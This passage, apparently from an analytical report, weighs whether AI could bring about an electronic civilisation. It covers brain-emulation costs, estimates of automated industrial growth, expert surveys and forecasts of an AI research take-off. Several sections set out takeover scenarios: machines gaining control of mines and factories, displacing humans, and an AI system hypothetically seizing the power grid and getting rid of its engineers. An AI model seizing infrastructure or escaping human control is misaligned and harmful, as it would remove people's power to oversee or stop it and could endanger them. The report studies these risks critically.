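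Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same estimate. He guesses that emulating a mouse would cost about a billion dollars in the 2030s, and a human tens of billions by the late 2040s, which presumably assumes cheaper scanning. The costs could be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. He doubts that AI would save much time, since the work involves dozens of steps in sequence, many of them on real tissue.

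He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would not give Bolonkin's dictator or Moravec's patient the immortality they wanted. Hanson's companies couldn't copy a skilled engineer either, though they might be able to train a generic mind.

### AI would probably get there first

Hanson assumed that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. In 2026 AI is proving famous theorems, but nobody has yet emulated a fly.

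Emulations would also be expensive to run. Schons estimates that even a simple model of the human brain would need about 20,000 graphics chips, or 2,500 of the eight-chip servers that Binder describes. Each server costs about $425,000 including buildings, cooling and power, so one emulated person would cost over a billion dollars. Binder calculates that one such server could replace more than a hundred workers if AI were as capable as people and needed 1,000 teraflops to match a brain. An emulation needs far more hardware than an AI system doing the same job because it has to reproduce what every neuron does. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work.

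An electronic population could therefore be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's existing computers could replace about 20 million expert researchers if AI were good enough. The $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025 would buy nearly 900,000 of Binder's servers, enough to replace about 116 million workers. The servers would use about 11 gigawatts of electricity, or 92 watts for each worker replaced, close to what a human body uses.

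These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain span four orders of magnitude. They also measure only how many copies of an AI system the hardware could run, and a system that can't finish a job alone doesn't replace anybody, however many copies there are.

### Factories that build factories

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that the machines' takeover would be complete once they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Today's AI can do part of the improving, but it depends on people for nearly everything else. People mine the copper, build the power stations and replace failed chips. Without technicians, the world's AI systems would gradually stop working as data centres failed. The machines that print the most advanced chips all come from one Dutch company, ASML, which relies on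 thousands of suppliers for parts.

Robots would have to take over all of this work. Humanoid robots now cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and Binder accepts that they may lack the dexterity and intelligence for most jobs. He assumes mass production would cut the price to $30,000. A robot that did $30 worth of work an hour almost around the clock would then pay for itself in six weeks.

The economy could not double that quickly, because robots also need steel, electricity and factories, which need more steel and electricity. Binder used American government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it uses. From these he calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if the only new technology were the AI and robots that replace workers. The table shows how his estimate changes as he includes more of the real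 costs. Its last column compares the result with a world economy that doubles every 20 years.

| What the estimate includes | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, with factories staffed day and night | 10 months | 25 times |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 23 times |
| Also poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels | 12 months | 20 times |
| Also the time to build and deliver equipment | 14 months | 17 times |
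| Also goods that people consume | 26 months | 9 times |

The economy would first need several years to shift from services to heavy industry. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that physical production would then double roughly every year. The calculation assumes full automation rather than predicting it. Binder argues that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen.

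Hanson's economy doubles about 20 times as fast as Binder's. Much of the gap comes from energy. By Binder's figures, steelworks produce enough steel to replace themselves in under three weeks, and makers of machine tools need about a month. But at today's costs, solar power stations take 19 months to generate the electricity needed to replace themselves, so the power supply limits how fast industry can grow.

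Better technology could greatly shorten that wait. Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last for decades, and a fast-growing economy could use thin panels that lasted only a year. Binder estimates that such a system, including the factories that make it, could double every nine to 23 days. The design depends on some technologies that nobody yet produces at scale. Chips and robots may also limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are much longer. Physics therefore does not rule out Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks, but no existing industry grows nearly that fast.

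Growth that fast could not last long on Earth. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and solar panels covering all its land would supply about 6,000. That leaves room for a little over eight doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling every 14 months, or about six months at one every three weeks. After that, industry would have to use energy more efficiently, find another source or move into space. Binder argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier and that competition would make it difficult for anyone to hold back. Covering the land would cause problems for people sooner, because they need some of it to grow food.

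### Three different outcomes

"Electronic civilisation" can suggest three quite different futures, and faster science alone leads to none of them.

| Outcome | What else it needs | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many electronic workers in a human society | AI that can do most jobs alone, for less than people cost, where the law allows it | Begun in software and some research |
| A self-sustaining electronic society | Machines that can run mines, chip factories and power stations without people, and control of those resources | People still do essential work throughout the supply chain |
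| Displacement of humans | Machines that take what people need, and people who cannot or will not stop them | Developers cannot yet guarantee what an AI system will want |

Science can speed up without producing any electronic workers. AlphaFold, for example, only predicts protein structures, so it is a tool and not a member of society. Many tools like it could transform science while people still made every decision. Electronic workers would need general ability, and employers would have to prefer them to people.

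A large electronic workforce would not be a society of its own if people owned the computers and could switch them off. To become one, it would need a complete industrial base, which could take years to build even after the designs existed. Faster science would help by producing better robots and simpler ways to make chips. People would also have to give the machines control of mines and factories, or fail to stop them from taking it. In Moravec's scenario, voters never hand over the Earth, and an electronic society arises only because they let some machines leave.

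A self-sustaining electronic society would not have to displace people either. The two could trade or live apart, as long as the machines respected human property or had no use for it. Bolonkin's case for displacement depends on machines that want unlimited growth and care nothing for people. But in his own account, electronic beings can live anywhere in the solar system, so they would have less need to displace people and would not have to dig up Earth.

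People could also lose control before machines could manage without them. An AI system that seized the power grid in 2026 would still need human engineers to repair it. If it got rid of them, both people and the AI system would lose power.

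## Expert surveys, forecasts and their record

In the large surveys of AI researchers, the questions closest to this one are about a tenfold acceleration and machines that outperform people, and respondents disagreed on both. The surveys don't cover a thousandfold acceleration or an electronic civilisation.

### What AI researchers expect

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of 1,634 researchers, 352 (21 per cent) replied. Some of them judged how likely it was that an argument much like Good's was broadly correct. According to this argument, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, better AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years progress could be more than ten times as fast.

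| Answer | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Researchers' median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an earlier poll with a similar result, in which experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI.

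*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 repeat of the 2016 survey, with 2,778 replies from about 15 per cent of those invited. The median answer on Good's argument was still "about even". It had been the same in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. People may answer such an abstract question more from their general outlook than from recent evidence.

The wording of the question changed the forecasts far more than the seven years from 2016 to 2023 did. In 2016, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, or by about 2061. When they were asked about machines that could do every occupation, which amounts to nearly the same thing, their answer was 122 years, or about 2138. By 2023, the two dates were 2047 and 2116, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

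The answers about AI research are even odder. North American researchers expected machines to be able to replace surgeons in 41 years but AI researchers only in 124 years, well after they expected machines to be able to do all tasks. An intelligence explosion depends on automating AI research, so these surveys are a poor guide to when one could start.

### Interviews and forecasting panels

In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers directly about automated AI research in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But 16 had technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power was the most commonly mentioned limit, coming up in 11 interviews.

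The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI systems that build their successors faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth". Exponential growth can be fast or slow, so participants could accept the definition while imagining very different speeds. The sample was also far from random. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. The figure of 20 out of 25 is therefore weak evidence about the field as a whole.

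The disagreement between company researchers and academics is more informative. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff see new models before anyone else, which is a good reason to listen to them. But people who believe in fast progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need investors to believe in it too. Academics face the opposite pressure. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

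Forecasting panels try to reduce such biases by including superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. Panel members estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks, for at most five times the cost. The median expert expected this in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

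Those dates assume that such AI arrives this century, which both groups thought 80 per cent likely. Allowing for the other 20 per cent moves the experts' even-odds date to roughly the late 2050s. The panel also had to forecast when most of its members would agree that such AI exists, which could be some time after it arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute had already corrected an earlier report over a similar question, because the report had presented forecasts of how many panellists would later choose a scenario as if they were the probability of that scenario.

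The panel's median expert forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80 per cent reliability. Within weeks, while the survey was still open, METR measured a limit of 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 20 minutes short of the forecast.

METR (2025) had run a smaller study with the institute on the effects of automated AI research. It asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, so that AI advanced as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2023. The study measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. The median expert gave this acceleration a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8 per cent.

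The two groups moved much closer together when they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' estimate was then 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 18 per cent. But they still disagreed widely about how faster AI progress would affect the world. They were asked about disasters on the scale of Covid and a doubling of world energy use in a single year, which is about the pace of Binder's fully automated industry. Experts put the chance of each extreme event above 18 per cent and superforecasters put it below half a per cent, and the gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration of AI. With 18 participants, these numbers are only suggestive.

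### How a forecast reaches a multiplier of 2,000

The best-known forecast with a figure near a thousand is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain its numbers in *Takeoff Forecast*. Their progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI doing research than with people alone. They estimated it for four stages, holding the computing power used for training fixed.

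| Stage | Multiplier | Time to the next stage for people alone | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does all research coding, 30 times as fast as the best engineer | 5 | 4 years | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher: also as good as the best scientist at choosing experiments | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best scientist | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
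| Artificial superintelligence: far better than people at every mental task | 2,000 | | |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that even instant coding would give only a fivefold gain, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. They calculated this figure by multiplying several guesses. For example, they thought that moving computers quickly to the most urgent project would help by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and wasting fewer experiments by a factor of 1.2 to 2.

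The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they rejected because it "feels too high". They used informal polls instead. They estimated that a team thinking 30 times as fast would progress only about seven times as fast, or 22 per cent of the full gain, because it would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best. They then roughly halved the result to 26, because copies of one system share the same blind spots. A poll of five current or former employees of AI companies gave 24 after similar adjustments.

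The remaining factor of 80 comes almost entirely from better judgement about which experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best colleague instead of the median one. From eight replies, they estimated that the difference in judgement alone would speed up research by a factor of 3.25. They defined the superintelligent researcher as two such gaps above the best human, which gives 3.25 squared, or about 10. They multiplied this by another 8 for the last stage.

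This makes the result very sensitive to what eight people said. If the gap were 2 instead of 3.25, the same steps would give a final multiplier of about 350, and if it were 5, over 11,000. Nobody has observed judgement above the human range, so there is no way to check whether the gaps stay the same size there.

Even if all the estimates were right, AI software would improve roughly 150 times as fast on average during the take-off, rather than 2,000 times as fast throughout, because the three intervals add up to 118 years of human work in about nine months. The 95-year estimate is extremely uncertain, with an 80 per cent range of 2.4 to a million years. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* criticises the scenario, in which the multiplier reaches 2,500, for giving too little detail about which activities make up AI research. Without a list of those activities, it is hard to know which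 abilities AI would need to speed up all of them.

The multiplier applies only to AI software. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about half of AI progress comes from more computing power, so a 2,000-fold speed-up of software would make AI progress overall about 1,000 times as fast. That is the closest any of these forecasts comes to the claimed thousandfold speed-up, but it is not an estimate for science. Software research sped up 2,000-fold would do five and a half years of human work in a day, but a human cell would still take about a day to divide.

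### How the forecasters have changed their minds

The scenario's most likely date was 2027, though its writers' median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, published a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. The old model ignored the growing difficulty of software research, and an error in it exaggerated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated.

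The new model also predicted a slower take-off. In the original, each doubling of the multiplier took about 30 per cent less time than the last. With the new median settings, improvements in judgement alone would make each doubling take 20 per cent longer, so they could not sustain an explosion, although they could in 38 per cent of the simulations. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accounted for the time needed to train each new system, which made very fast take-offs even less likely.

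The forecast dates, however, have since moved earlier again, towards the original ones. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a less than 4 per cent chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's figures implied.

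It is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but a median that moves by years in both directions within 20 months deserves wide error bars. The latest revision relies mainly on METR's assessment, so it is not independent support for that assessment. The revision concerns when AI will be able to do AI research, not the multipliers of 250 and 2,000. Those describe systems that don't exist yet, so they remain untested.

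### Predictions with dates

Older predictions can be checked. The table includes Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and two surveys of AI researchers.

| Prediction | Made in | Expected date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 1965 | by 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec: human-level AI on supercomputers | 1988 | 2010 | Missed; in 1999 he changed it to 2040 |
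| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 1993 | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 1999 | 2029 | Open |
| Bolonkin: electronic bodies and immortality that most people in rich countries can afford | 1999 | 2020–2030 | Nothing close exists |
| Kurzweil: a brain's worth of computing for $1,000 | 2001 | 2023 | Missed |
| Legg: even odds of human-level AI | 2001 | 2028 | Open |
| Survey: AI matches the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | about 2050 | AI got there far sooner |
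| Survey: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | 2024 | about 2054 | A mathematician working with AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026 |

The period Vinge predicted has four years left. AI already surpasses nearly everyone at proving theorems, but it is much weaker at deciding which problems are worth solving, so his prediction has not clearly come true. Bolonkin's prediction has almost no chance of coming true, given the state of brain emulation.

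Kurzweil's record for the 2020s is mixed. His date of 2029 for human-level AI looked eccentric in 1999 and is now earlier than the panel's median but later than some AI researchers expect. His hardware forecast was too optimistic. He estimated the brain's computing power at 20,000 teraflops, which would cost about $180,000 at the server price Binder gives. He also expected that by 2030 people would enter virtual reality through tiny robots in the brain, and no such technology is close to existing.

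Sceptical forecasts about AI in mathematics were badly wrong. In 2016 researchers expected AI to need about 43 years to routinely choose and prove theorems good enough for top journals. In the 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI can now prove such theorems, though it cannot yet choose them. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

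The researchers surveyed in 2016 were, however, too optimistic about physical work. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none could by then. Speeding up science a thousandfold would need both the ability to prove theorems and the ability to do physical work, so an accurate forecast about theorems doesn't guarantee an accurate one about laboratories.

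Todd compared forecasts from the past 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, even though they had the most to gain from exaggerating. However, Todd chose which forecasts to include, and many concerned benchmarks or revenue, where growth was easy to measure. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or total output by now.

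Some benchmark forecasts were also too high. Forecasters expected the top score on a widely used programming test to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but the best model got 81. In the same exercise, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups were reasonably accurate, so the year's test scores don't show which group is right about a take-off.
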